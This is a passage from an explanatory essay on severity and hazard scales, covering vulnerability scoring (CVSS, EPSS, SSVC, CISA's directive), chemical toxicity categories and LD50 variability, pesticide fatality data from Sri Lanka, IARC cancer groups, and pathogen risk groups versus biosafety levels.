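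They judge a repair policy by three numbers. Effort is the share of all flaws that the policy says to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that it catches. Efficiency is the share of its repairs that went to flaws attackers exploited. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares a common CVSS policy with an EPSS cut-off chosen to give about the same coverage:

| Policy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
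|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| Fix the top flaws by EPSS version 4 | 6% | About the same | 47% |

Of 239,000 flaws, the CVSS policy requires fixing about 121,000 and the EPSS policy about 14,000. Each group includes roughly 7,000 flaws that attackers exploit within the month.

Version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026 and should do even better. Empirical Security reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, using a measure where a random ranking gets about 0.025 and a perfect one gets 1.

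All of these figures come from the company that builds the model. The test is also fairly easy, since it counts flaws that attackers have been exploiting for years, and continued exploitation is easier to predict than new exploitation. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, set a harder test. They took the flaws that the NVD published from mid-March to December 2025 and looked up each one's scores as of 30 days after publication. They excluded any flaw already in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They then selected the 5% of flaws that ranked highest under each system, which came to 1,919 flaws per system.

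Over the following 180 days, CISA added 40 of the eligible flaws to its catalogue. Picking at random would have included about two of them. The CVSS list included 5 and the EPSS list 16, while 21 were on neither. For flaws from the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS list included 4 out of 11 and the EPSS list 3. Those numbers are too small to overturn the earlier result, but they are a reason not to expect EPSS to have the same lead every time.

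Ties were a serious problem for CVSS. Of its 1,919 places, 1,678 went to flaws that scored exactly 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo had to fill those places by publication date because the flaws had identical scores. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only 9 of the 40.

Disagreement between scorers also affected the result. A week after publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a score of 9.9 from an outside organisation, which put it on the CVSS list. By day 30 NVD had scored it 8.8, which took precedence, and the flaw dropped off the list. Meanwhile its EPSS probability had risen from 3.5% to 63.8%. CISA added it to the catalogue in March 2026.

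Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, are much more critical of EPSS. They found that fewer than 20% of 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue had reached an EPSS probability of 0.5 before CISA listed them. They conclude that EPSS is unreliable as a predictor on its own.

But a cut-off of 0.5 is too strict, because a flaw with a 10% chance of attack in the next month is far more dangerous than the typical flaw and belongs near the top of the queue. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the paper on EPSS version 3, reported 82% coverage with a cut-off of 0.088. More worryingly, 22% of the flaws had no EPSS score before CISA listed them, and a forecast cannot help with a flaw that attackers find first. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* points out that EPSS is also biased towards the kinds of flaw that sensors commonly detect,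 because it learns from the attacks that sensors pick up.

Koscinski and colleagues also scored 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024, of which 13 were in CISA's catalogue. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of at least 7.0, but it also placed more than half of all 600 flaws in its top three bins.

### What happens at a cut-off

Many organisations turn the score into a rule with a threshold. Empirical Security gives figures for several possible thresholds:

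| Fix everything at or above | Effort | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 50.5% | 76.8% |
| 9.0 | 14.4% | 40.4% |
| 9.8 | 10% | 30% |
| 9.9 | 2.3% | 9.5% |

If a team chose flaws at random, the share of exploited flaws it fixed (coverage) would equal the share of all flaws it fixed (effort). Choosing by very high scores does better than that, because flaws scored 9.8 and above were about three times as likely as the average flaw to be exploited. But a team with time to fix 5% of its flaws has no suitable threshold, because lowering the threshold by one step raises effort from 2.3% to 10%.

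The payment-card industry set its threshold much lower. Under its scanning rules, a merchant's internet-facing system failed if it had a flaw with a base score of 4.0 or above. Version 2's "medium" band also starts at 4.0, so Allodi and Massacci's table gives a rough estimate of the rule's effects. The rule catches nearly all the exploited flaws and also flags three quarters of the others.

When a score decides whether a system passes a payment-card scan, people have a reason to care more about the number than about the answers behind it. The survey by Wunder and colleagues included a web server that shows visitors which software version it runs. This helps an attacker look up known flaws but does no damage by itself, and some raters thought it shouldn't count as a vulnerability. The NVD scores it 5.3, high enough to fail the scan. Commenting on problems of this kind, one participant admitted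 to arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score. That one false answer would lower the web server's score to 2.4, which would pass.

The pressure can also push scores up. Bug-bounty platforms, which pay researchers for reporting flaws, often score a flaw's potential damage differently from the NVD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may emphasize the damage to strengthen their claim to a reward, but they did not test this.

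Heartbleed is the best-known case of a dangerous flaw with an unremarkable score. The flaw, which came to light in 2014, was in OpenSSL, the encryption software on a large share of the world's web servers. It let anyone on the internet repeatedly read small pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or the server's secret keys. Version 2 of CVSS gave it 5.0, or "medium". The loss of confidentiality counted as "partial" because attackers got fragments of memory rather than every file on the machine, and the formula could not account for how valuable those fragments were. Version 3.1 scores it 7.5.

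The payment-card rule would have covered Heartbleed, but a company that fixed only flaws rated "high" would have left it open. Similarly, Wunder and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which most of 40 heavily publicised flaws scored lower than its authors expected.

### The case for CVSS

People who use CVSS know about most of these problems and still want it. About 80% of survey participants called it useful, even though an overwhelming majority agreed that scores differ depending on who calculates them. Several valued it as a common language. When a vendor tells a customer that a flaw scores 9.8, both have at least a rough idea of what that means. A typical assessment also takes only five minutes.

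Its defenders add that CVSS was never meant to measure risk, so a poor record at predicting attacks is not a failure. This seems right about the purpose of CVSS, but 59% of the survey's participants said that their workplace used it to decide what to fix first, and 56% said that their workplace used it to assess risk. Only 55% used the optional scores that adjust for current threats or local conditions. Many organisations therefore rely on the base score alone to set priorities or assess risk, although its maintainers say it is not enough for that.

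There is little evidence on how well CVSS measures severity itself, apart from the agreement of its own maintainers. Koscinski and colleagues describe the lack of data on the damage done by exploited flaws as a significant barrier to research. Studies have mostly tested CVSS against exploitation because that is the outcome people record.

One participant in the survey said, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring." The success of EPSS, which takes the CVSS answers as inputs, suggests that the answers to those questions are useful even when the resulting score is not.

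### A decision tree in place of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) keeps the questions and drops the scoring. CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon brought out the first version in 2019 as its own attempt to improve on CVSS. The analyst works through a short series of questions, each with two or three possible answers, and arrives at an instruction. CISA's version has four questions:

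- Exploitation: is there no sign of an attack, public attack code, or an active attack?
- Automatable: can an attacker automate the steps from finding a target to breaking in?
- Technical impact: does the attacker gain partial or total control of the software, or total access to its information?
- Mission and well-being: is the harm to the organisation's essential work and to the public low, medium or high?

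There are four possible results. "Track" and "Track*" both mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, but "Track*" also means monitoring it more closely. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

If attackers have started using the web-server takeover that scores 9.8 in CVSS, exploitation is active. The flaw is automatable because a program can find vulnerable servers and break into them unaided, and its technical impact is total. The last answer depends on what the server is used for. If it only displays a staff canteen's menu, the harm is low and the result is "Attend". If a hospital needs it to treat patients, the harm is high and the result is "Act", although the base score is 9.8 in both cases.

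The tree has 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 paths, few enough for a group to discuss each one and decide what should happen. It avoids the arithmetic that the Carnegie Mellon critics objected to, but someone still has to use judgment to choose the result for every path.

The last question in CISA's tree, about harm to mission and well-being, can dominate the outcome. Koscinski and colleagues ran the tree on the 600 Microsoft flaws three times, with that harm set to low, medium and high. The tree gave its top label, "Act", to all 13 of the known exploited flaws on the high setting, 8 on the medium setting and none on the low one. On the medium setting no other flaw got that label, but this doesn't show that the tree can predict exploitation. The raters had answered "active" for any flaw in CISA's catalogue, so the exploitation record was already an input.

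### CISA's directive of June 2026

On 10 June 2026, CISA required civilian federal agencies to use a tree of this kind. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 sets repair deadlines using four factors: whether the machine is reachable from the public internet, whether the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control.

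CISA (2026) describes the directive as harmonising and improving two earlier ones. Directive 19-02, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix "critical" flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days for "high" ones, so the severity band set the deadline. Directive 22-01, from 2021, created the catalogue and ordered agencies to fix the flaws listed in it. The new directive contains no CVSS score.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lays out all 16 combinations, which reduce to this table:

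| Machine | Attack | Control gained | Deadline if not in the catalogue | Deadline if in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Not automatable | Partial or total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| Internal | Automatable | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Internal | Automatable | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |
| Public | Not automatable | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Public | Not automatable | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |
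| Public | Automatable | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Public | Automatable | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |

The forensic check is a search for signs that an attacker has already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder who got in earlier.

The deadline for fixing the web-server takeover flaw is three days on a public machine, even if nobody has exploited it yet, and 60 days on an internal one. If CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue, the deadline is three days on either machine, and the agency must also do the forensic check. An agency can also change its deadline by changing the conditions that determine it, for example by taking the machine off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's law-firm summary, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

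The tree also distinguishes between the data leak and the website outage that both score 7.5 in CVSS. Under the directive, total disclosure of information counts as total impact, so the leak has a three-day deadline on a public machine if the attack can be automated and nobody has exploited the flaw. The outage gives the attacker only limited control, so its deadline is 14 days.

AI was part of the reason CISA issued *BOD 26-04* in 2026. The directive warns that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack on those who haven't installed it. Inside Privacy reports that CISA also pointed to the effect of AI on the number of flaws people find. More flaws and less time both make it more harmful to spend the first week on the wrong repairs. The directive therefore tightens some deadlines, relaxes others, and tells agencies to leave the least risky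 flaws until the next major upgrade.

CISA has also dealt with rater disagreement by doing most of the rating itself. It publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every flaw, so an agency only has to work out whether its own machine is exposed. Two agencies with the same flaw on similar machines should now get the same deadline. But CISA's answers can still be wrong, and any mistake will reach every agency.

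The approach is spreading beyond the agencies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. It will take longer to learn whether the new deadlines prevent more break-ins than the old ones.

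## Chemical toxicity and hazard classes

A chemical's toxicity category usually starts from a measurement, unlike a CVSS score, which starts from an analyst's answers to questions. To measure how poisonous a substance is when swallowed, a laboratory traditionally gives each group of rats a different single dose and counts the deaths. Suppose one rat in ten dies at 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, five in ten die at 50 and nine in ten die at 125. The LD50, the dose that kills half of the animals, is then about 50 mg/kg. A more poisonous substance has a lower LD50.

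Doses form a ratio scale, so a substance with an LD50 of 25 is twice as potent, by this measure, as one with an LD50 of 50. CVSS scores can't be compared this way. But the LD50 is only one point on a dose-response curve, and two substances with the same LD50 can kill quite different numbers of animals at a tenth of that dose.

### From a dose to a category

The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) is a set of UN rules that governments can write into their own laws, so that a drum of solvent carries much the same warnings wherever it goes. It covers dangers of many kinds, from explosions to cancer. For acute toxicity, meaning the harm from a single dose or from several within 24 hours, UNECE's *Health Hazards* (2009) sets out five categories with numerical cut-offs. These are the ones for swallowing:

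| Category | LD50 (mg/kg) | Top of the band divided by the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | No lower limit |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | 10 |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | 6 |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | 6.7 |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | 2.5 |

The spacing is roughly logarithmic, since each of the middle bands covers a six- to tenfold range of doses and only the last covers a much smaller one. This suits the subject because measured LD50s run from about 0.02 to 10,000 mg/kg. If the five bands were each 1,000 mg/kg wide, nearly every substance that concerns a poisons unit would be in the first.

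The category numbers also don't show how large the differences in potency are. Any category 1 substance is at least 60 times as potent as any category 4 substance, though the numbers are only three apart. Within category 2, substances at 6 mg/kg and 45 mg/kg get the same label.

Governments can leave out parts of the system. The EU uses only the first four categories, according to the legal text in REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic*. A substance with an LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg is therefore in category 5 under the UN scheme but has no acute toxicity category in the EU. Skin contact has its own, higher cut-offs, with category 1 extending to 50 mg/kg instead of 5.

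### Adding up a mixture

Most people encounter chemicals in products with several ingredients, and companies rarely want to test the toxicity of every formulation on rats. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, tells companies to classify a product's hazards using test results for the whole product if they have any. If they don't, they use test results for a similar product, and if there are none, they calculate the hazards from the ingredients.

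The calculation uses an acute toxicity estimate (ATE) for each ingredient. This is its LD50 where someone has measured one. Where a test has shown only a range, it is a converted value, a single number that stands in for the range. If *C*(*i*) is the percentage of ingredient *i* in the product, then:

100 ÷ ATE(product) = Σ *C*(*i*) ÷ ATE(*i*)

Suppose a cleaning product contains 10% of an ingredient with a toxicity estimate of 25 mg/kg and 90% water. The right-hand side is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4, so the product's estimate is 100 ÷ 0.4 = 250 mg/kg, which is category 3. If the manufacturer cuts the ingredient to 4%, the right-hand side falls to 0.16 and the estimate rises to 625 mg/kg, which is category 4.

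If the 10% version also contains 20% of a second ingredient at 500 mg/kg, that ingredient contributes 20 ÷ 500 = 0.04. This is a tenth of the first ingredient's contribution, although there is twice as much of the second, so the estimate drops only from 250 to 227.

This is the kind of weighted sum an AI evaluator would want. The amount of each ingredient corresponds to the success rate, and its weight is 1 ÷ ATE. The weights are on a ratio scale, and laboratory tests determine the ratio between any two of them. One gram of the first ingredient counts as much as 20 grams of the second because it takes 20 times as much of the second to kill half of the rats. Harmless ingredients appropriately get a weight of zero.

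The formula assumes that ingredients don't strengthen or weaken each other, which isn't always true of pesticides. The final step also discards most of the information. The cleaning product moves from category 3 to category 4 when the ingredient falls below 8.3%, so a manufacturer who lowers the concentration from 8.4% to 8.2% gets a milder label for almost the same liquid.

REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic* also lets a company that dilutes a tested product with something no more toxic choose between keeping the original product's classification and using the formula. Two companies could therefore both follow the rules and label the same diluted product differently.

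### When laboratories repeat the test

*Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) collected 7,574 results for 2,441 chemicals that each had more than one result on record. Repeat studies gave the same hazard category only about 60% of the time. Results for 969 of the chemicals fell into more than one GHS category, and results for two fell into four. The most extreme disagreement was over iridium tetrachloride, with one LD50 of 4.67 mg/kg (category 1) and another of 1,560 mg/kg (category 4).

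For each category, Karmaus and colleagues took every chemical that at least one study had placed there and looked at all the studies of those chemicals:

| At least one study found | Studies that found the same category | More severe | Milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 53.3% | – | 46.6% |
| Category 2 | 48.9% | 7.7% | 43.4% |
| Category 3 | 61.9% | 7.3% | 30.8% |
| Category 4 | 66.1% | 12.1% | 21.8% |
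| Category 5 | 75.0% | 25.0% | – |

Agreement is worst for the most toxic chemicals, where a mistake matters most. This is probably partly because strong poisons are rare. When most chemicals are fairly mild, a result of 1 or 2 is more likely to be a chance error than a result of 4 or 5.

These percentages could be wrong in either direction. They include the study that originally put the chemical in the category, which inflates agreement. The category 1 figure corresponds to 104 results out of about 195. Setting aside one agreeing result for each of the 53 chemicals leaves 51 out of 142, or 36%. But the databases often didn't show whether two identical results came from two studies or from one study listed twice, so the researchers kept just one. That removed some real agreement, and chemicals whose results were all identical dropped out.

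The researchers found no difference in structure, physical properties or use that separated the chemicals with erratic test results from those with consistent ones. They concluded that the variation probably comes from the animals or from how laboratories run the test, but they had too little detail on the rats' strain, age and sex to say which.

The doses agree better than the categories do. Karmaus and colleagues put the margin of uncertainty around an LD50 at a factor of about 1.7 either way, so a true value of 5 mg/kg could easily be measured as 2.9 or 8.7. That is decent precision on a scale that covers more than five powers of ten, but the categories are narrow compared with the margin. Category 3 runs from 50 to 300 mg/kg, and only chemicals between about 87 and 173 mg/kg are far enough from both edges for the whole margin to fit inside. Any other chemical in the category could plausibly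 belong in an adjacent one.

Wider bands make classification slightly more consistent. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses four categories, with cut-offs at 50, 500 and 5,000 mg/kg, and 809 of the same chemicals fell into more than one category, compared with 969 under the GHS. But wider bands also make the labels less precise, so a substance at 2 mg/kg is in the same category as one at 45 mg/kg.

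The LD50 became the standard anyway. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*, a review from March 2026, found that most guideline animal tests became official through historical precedent, without a validation process. Regulators now want to replace these tests with computer models and cell cultures, and they judge the replacements by how well their results match those from rats. A second rat study would match the recorded category no more than 60% of the time, so a 60% match rate doesn't show that a replacement is worse than the rat test.

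### When companies classify the same substance

Companies that sell a hazardous substance in the EU have to classify it and send the result to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which publishes the classifications in an inventory. Companies with the same substance must "make every effort" to agree on one entry. ECHA reported in March 2013 that about 25% of substances had differing classifications (ECHA, 2013).

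Some of the differences were legitimate, because one company's product may contain an impurity that another's doesn't, or come as a powder instead of a solid block. Others arose because companies had different data or read the same data differently. Plain errors, such as a wrong hazard statement, were also common.

Inconsistency between classifications seems to have got worse. DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports that the inventory contains many different classifications for most substances, and warns that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) doesn't check the entries for accuracy. Readers usually can't tell from the inventory why two entries differ, and Microsoft's customers have the same problem with the severity ratings of its software flaws.

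The 25% is lower than the 61% of flaws on which the US vulnerability database and outside scorers disagreed. The comparison isn't fair, since CVSS scores can differ by as little as a tenth of a point and many companies may have copied their classification from a supplier or a common dossier. Still, the 25% suggests that basing a scale on a measurement doesn't by itself produce agreement on the final rating.

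### Rat doses and human deaths

The LD50 is useful to a regulator only if it helps predict how toxic a chemical is to people. Most chemicals have little human evidence to check it against. Pesticides are an exception, because people in farming regions have often used them to attempt suicide.

The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts pesticides into its own classes, also based mainly on rat LD50s. For solids taken by mouth, class Ia ("extremely hazardous") covers LD50s up to 5 mg/kg, class Ib ("highly hazardous") up to 50 and class II ("moderately hazardous") up to 500. Class III ("slightly hazardous") is above that. The cut-offs for liquids are four times as high.

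Dawson, Eddleston and colleagues followed 9,302 patients who came to two rural hospitals in Sri Lanka between 2002 and 2008 after deliberately swallowing a single pesticide (*Acute Human Lethal Toxicity of Agricultural Pesticides*, 2010). About 10% died. Within class II, the share of patients who died ranged from zero for several pesticides to 42.7% for the weedkiller paraquat.

Some of the zeros come from a handful of patients and mean little, but the large groups are more reliable. Chlorpyrifos, dimethoate and paraquat have nearly the same LD50 in rats, between 135 and about 150 mg/kg, yet case fatality was 7.6% for chlorpyrifos, 20.6% for dimethoate and 42.7% for paraquat. Carbofuran, with an LD50 of 8 mg/kg, is in the more severe class Ib, but only 5 of 479 patients died. A regulator who relied on the classes would restrict carbofuran before paraquat, although paraquat patients were about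 40 times as likely to die.

Dawson and colleagues give several reasons why rats are a poor guide to how deadly a pesticide is to people. Rats break down some insecticides better than people do. They also get no treatment, whereas hospitals have antidotes for some pesticides and can do little about others. Case fatality also depends on the strength of the product and how much a person drinks, so it reflects more than the toxicity of the poison. The LD50 may therefore describe the hazard to rats well but still be a poor basis for deciding which pesticides farmers should have.

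The classes still had some use. Dawson and colleagues cite an Indian study in which class I pesticides killed between 17% and 60% of patients and no class II pesticide reached that range. Sri Lanka withdrew all class I pesticides by 1995 and endosulfan, a class II insecticide, in 1998, and the number of suicides halved over that period. The rough scale was good enough to identify many of the worst products, but it failed later, when nearly everything still on sale was in the same class and the government needed to decide which products to remove next.

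### What bans based on human deaths achieved

Sri Lanka used the hospital data for that. Between 2008 and 2011 it banned paraquat, dimethoate and a third class II pesticide, fenthion. The three had accounted for 17.6% of admissions in the study and 47% of deaths. Dawson and colleagues predicted that the bans would reduce case fatality by 33% to 65%, depending on what people took instead.

In a follow-up, *Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka*, Buckley, Fahim and colleagues (2021) studied 34,902 patients at nine hospitals up to the end of 2019, including the original group. Case fatality fell from 10.5% in 2002–06 to 3.7% in 2013–19. Treatment improved over those years, so the bans don't account for the whole fall, but using a statistical model that adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the hospital and the year, the researchers attributed a 50–60% reduction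 to the bans. That is within the predicted range, and very few other severity scales have been used to make a forecast that proved accurate.

From 2013, Sri Lanka also banned several common pesticides for reasons other than acute poisoning. Buckley and colleagues found that these later bans did not contribute to the fall in case fatality. Nationally, suicides fell by 70% over two decades, with no apparent loss of farm output. That fall includes the effects of the earlier class I bans and no doubt of other changes in Sri Lankan life.

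Paraquat also shows how much the mixture formula's result can differ from what happens to people who are poisoned. Before the ban, its maker introduced a version designed to reduce absorption, and the permitted strength then fell from 20% to 6.5%. Case fatality dropped from 50% to 23%, probably because of these changes. If the other ingredients are harmless and paraquat's LD50 is 150 mg/kg, the formula estimates the 6.5% product's LD50 at about 2,300 mg/kg. That puts the product in category 5, the mildest in the UN scheme, and outside the EU's four categories, which cover only more toxic products.

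WHO's rules allow it to move a pesticide to a different class when the danger to people differs from what the LD50 indicates, but paraquat was still in class II in the 2019 classification. Buckley and colleagues want a pesticide to count as highly hazardous if more than 5% of patients die, which would reclassify paraquat and several others. Their evidence comes from nine hospitals in one country, Sri Lanka, and only one of the hospitals was still recruiting patients after 2016. The data probably don't miss many deaths, though, since most Sri Lankan pesticide deaths occur in hospital. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, a commentary on the 2010 study, called the human results "sharply discordant" with the WHO classes.

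Rat tests can grade a pesticide before it is sold, while a scale based on human deaths can grade it only after someone has died. Sri Lanka's experience supports starting with the animal result and changing the class when better evidence arrives. WHO has been slow to make such changes to its classification.

### Cancer groups grade the evidence

The GHS assigns acute toxicity categories by potency, with very strong poisons in category 1, but it assigns cancer categories by strength of evidence. Category 1A is for substances known to have the potential to cause cancer in people, 1B is for those presumed to have it, largely from animal studies, and 2 is for suspected carcinogens. A weak carcinogen therefore belongs in 1A if the evidence is excellent, while a powerful one that few people have studied may be in 2 or in no category.

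The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer in humans. Group 1 contains agents that do, group 2A those that probably do, and group 2B those that possibly do. Group 3 is for agents it can't classify. In 2015 IARC put processed meat in group 1, which already included tobacco smoking and asbestos, and red meat in group 2A.

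When IARC put processed meat in the same group as tobacco, many people thought this meant bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes. Kurt Straif of IARC told Euronews (2015) that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily was associated with a rise of about 18% in cancer risk, and that the risk was lower than from tobacco, which causes around 20 different cancers. If 50 people in 1,000 would otherwise get bowel cancer, an 18% rise would bring the number to 59. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) still explains that the groups show how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure.

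Using these groups as weights would count processed meat and tobacco equally. It would also raise a substance's weight whenever a convincing new study came out, even if the study confirmed that the effect was small.

### The dispute over the cancer groups

Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016) made the best-known case against classifying carcinogens by hazard identification in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded*. They trace the idea to the 1970s, when scientists expected to find fairly few carcinogens and remove them from use. Laboratories then began dosing rodents for most of their lives at the highest level the animals could tolerate, and about half of the chemicals tested caused tumours. So did about 60% of medicines, including some that millions of people take safely.

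Boobis and colleagues argue that asking only whether a chemical causes cancer is no longer useful. Some chemicals damage DNA directly and may have no safe dose. Others cause tumours only at doses that repeatedly injure tissue, and some act through a mechanism that rats have and humans don't. Boobis and colleagues note that IARC's top group of carcinogens includes both processed meat and sulfur mustard, a chemical weapon, although the two call for very different precautions.

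Their more practical complaint is about the consequences of a label. EU pesticide law bars products in cancer category 1A or 1B from the market, regardless of the results of the full risk assessment that the same law requires. They also warn that people take a top category seriously only while it is reserved for the worst cases, so adding more substances weakens it. They would use a quick hazard label as an early warning, then examine potency, mechanism and exposure before anyone acts on it.

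One of the ten authors worked for Syngenta, the pesticide company that sold paraquat in Sri Lanka, and several others were consultants. A system that requires more study before any restriction would suit a pesticide company, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

Dana Loomis and colleagues at IARC replied in 2017. According to Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques*, they accused Boobis and colleagues of confusing the scientific question of whether something causes cancer with the political question of what to do about it. They called the demand for a full risk assessment before any action "a political stance, not a scientific one". They also pointed out that many of IARC's findings rest on studies of people at real levels of exposure, and that the critics had largely left these studies out.

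Boobis and colleagues answered that IARC had in practice encouraged governments to skip the later steps. They accepted that IARC's groups might be useful for poorly tested chemicals or for habits such as diet, but they wanted IARC not to evaluate well-studied products that need regulatory approval. Food Packaging Forum noted that they didn't say who would decide when a product was well studied.

In *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, Infante went further than Loomis and described the attacks on IARC as a campaign by people with money at stake. Infante wrote that the campaign had drawn in members of the US Congress and threatened the agency's funding.

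IARC's groups don't measure the size of a danger, as IARC itself says, so the bacon headlines misread them. But IARC has more to do with how the groups are used than its defenders suggest. The introduction to its reports says that finding a cancer hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", and IARC allows that action to follow directly from the finding, without a risk assessment. A government that bans everything in the top group is using the label in a way that IARC permits, even though the label doesn't contain the information needed to judge whether a ban is worthwhile.

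IARC called the weedkiller glyphosate probably carcinogenic in 2015, and the European Food Safety Authority then concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Both bodies were judging hazard, and they differed over which studies to trust, especially the industry's unpublished ones. Boobis and colleagues treat the dispute as a failure of hazard labels, but a scale that included potency and exposure would not have settled that part of the dispute.

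### Titanium dioxide and the word "intrinsic"

EU law classifies a substance as a carcinogen only if it has the "intrinsic property" to cause cancer. A case about the white pigment titanium dioxide showed that the meaning of this phrase was unsettled.

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, toys, medicines and other products. In 2016 France proposed classifying it as a category 1B carcinogen when inhaled. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment preferred category 2, for suspected carcinogens, and in 2019 the European Commission adopted category 2 for powders containing at least 1% of particles no wider than 10 micrometres. Manufacturers and users challenged this in court, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022. The Court of Justice dismissed appeals by France and the Commission on 1 August 2025.

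The decisive point concerned an experiment in which rats that inhaled a great deal of the dust developed lung tumours. If their lungs held too much dust to clear it, the tumours might show little more than the effect of overloading a rat's lungs. The committee calculated how full the lungs were from the density of single particles, but fine particles clump together, and clumps take up more room for the same mass. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) explains that the lower court went too far by deciding for itself that the density figure was wrong. The annulment still stood, because the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors.

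The General Court's second reason was that the power to cause cancer was not an intrinsic property of titanium dioxide, because the tumours came from particles building up in the lungs in quantities that stopped the lungs from clearing them. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, disagreed, arguing that "intrinsic" must also cover dangers that come from a substance's form or physical state. The Court of Justice didn't rule on this because the first reason was enough to decide the case.

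Every poison in the GHS does harm only in sufficient quantity, so the same fact about titanium dioxide dust is not a good argument against giving it a cancer warning. A better argument is that other poorly soluble dusts seem to have the same effect in rats. This suggests that the danger comes from fine dust in general, and a warning on titanium dioxide alone could push buyers towards a substitute that is no safer. An AI evaluator would face a similar question with a model that can do something dangerous only when it has certain software tools, if almost any model with the same tools could do it too.

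Mayer Brown (2025), the law firm on the winning side, maintains that the General Court's reading of "intrinsic property" remains in force and may affect how courts interpret other undefined terms in the regulation. RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, points out that the regulation never defines the phrase and regrets that the judges didn't examine it. The institute still supports the "suspected" label as a precaution, because scientists disagree about whether human lungs could fill up as the rats' did. The campaign group foodwatch expects industry to challenge more hazard classes in court (*EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*). The law no longer requires sellers to label the powder as a suspected carcinogen.

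## Risk groups and containment levels for pathogens

Pathogens have no equivalent of the LD50. A committee that grades a virus has to weigh what doctors and biologists know about it and decide which of four short descriptions fits best. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) reprints the classic descriptions from the 2004 edition:

| Risk group | Disease | Spread | Treatment and prevention | Example |
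|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely to cause any in people or animals | – | – | Baker's yeast |
| 2 | Possible, but unlikely to be a serious hazard to staff or the public | Limited | Effective measures exist | *Salmonella* |
| 3 | Usually serious | Doesn't ordinarily pass from one individual to another | Effective measures exist | *Brucella*, which people mostly catch from livestock |
| 4 | Usually serious | Passes readily between individuals | Usually none | Ebola virus |

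There is no formula for assigning a group from these criteria. The descriptions use words such as "usually", "ordinarily" and "readily" without figures, so a committee can't look up whether a disease that kills 3% of patients is serious enough for group 3.

A serious disease may or may not spread readily and may or may not be treatable, but the descriptions of groups 3 and 4 also cover only two of these four combinations. Tuberculosis is serious, passes between people through the air and responds to antibiotics, so it fits neither description. Committees generally put it in group 3, which gives treatability more weight than spread. CVSS similarly weighs damage against ease of attack, but its formula shows how much each counts.

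Two of the three criteria depend partly on where the laboratory is. A vaccine that every Swiss hospital stocks may be unobtainable elsewhere, and an escaped pathogen is more likely to spread among people who have never been exposed to it. A risk group therefore reflects local conditions as well as the pathogen's hazard, although people often treat it as a fixed property of the organism.

### The organism and the job

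A containment level, usually called a biosafety level, grades precautions. It specifies the rooms, equipment, clothing and working habits that a piece of work requires. Level 1 is an ordinary bench with good hygiene. At level 4, staff work in a sealed facility, in suits with their own air supply or through the gloves of a sealed cabinet. (The AI company Anthropic later named its "AI safety levels" after these.)

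The containment level a pathogen needs depends on the planned work as well as its risk group. The two are easily confused because both scales run from 1 to 4, so a group 3 organism can seem to need a level 3 laboratory for any work. WHO gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood. The likelihood of contact depends on the task and on who is doing it.

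Treating a pathogen's risk group as its containment level could have restricted Covid-19 testing to level 3 laboratories. The EU put SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, in risk group 3 in 2020. But a standard diagnostic test detects the virus's genetic material in a swab without growing the virus. WHO's pandemic guidance therefore recommended precautions equivalent to level 2 for that kind of test, and level 3 for work that involved growing the virus.

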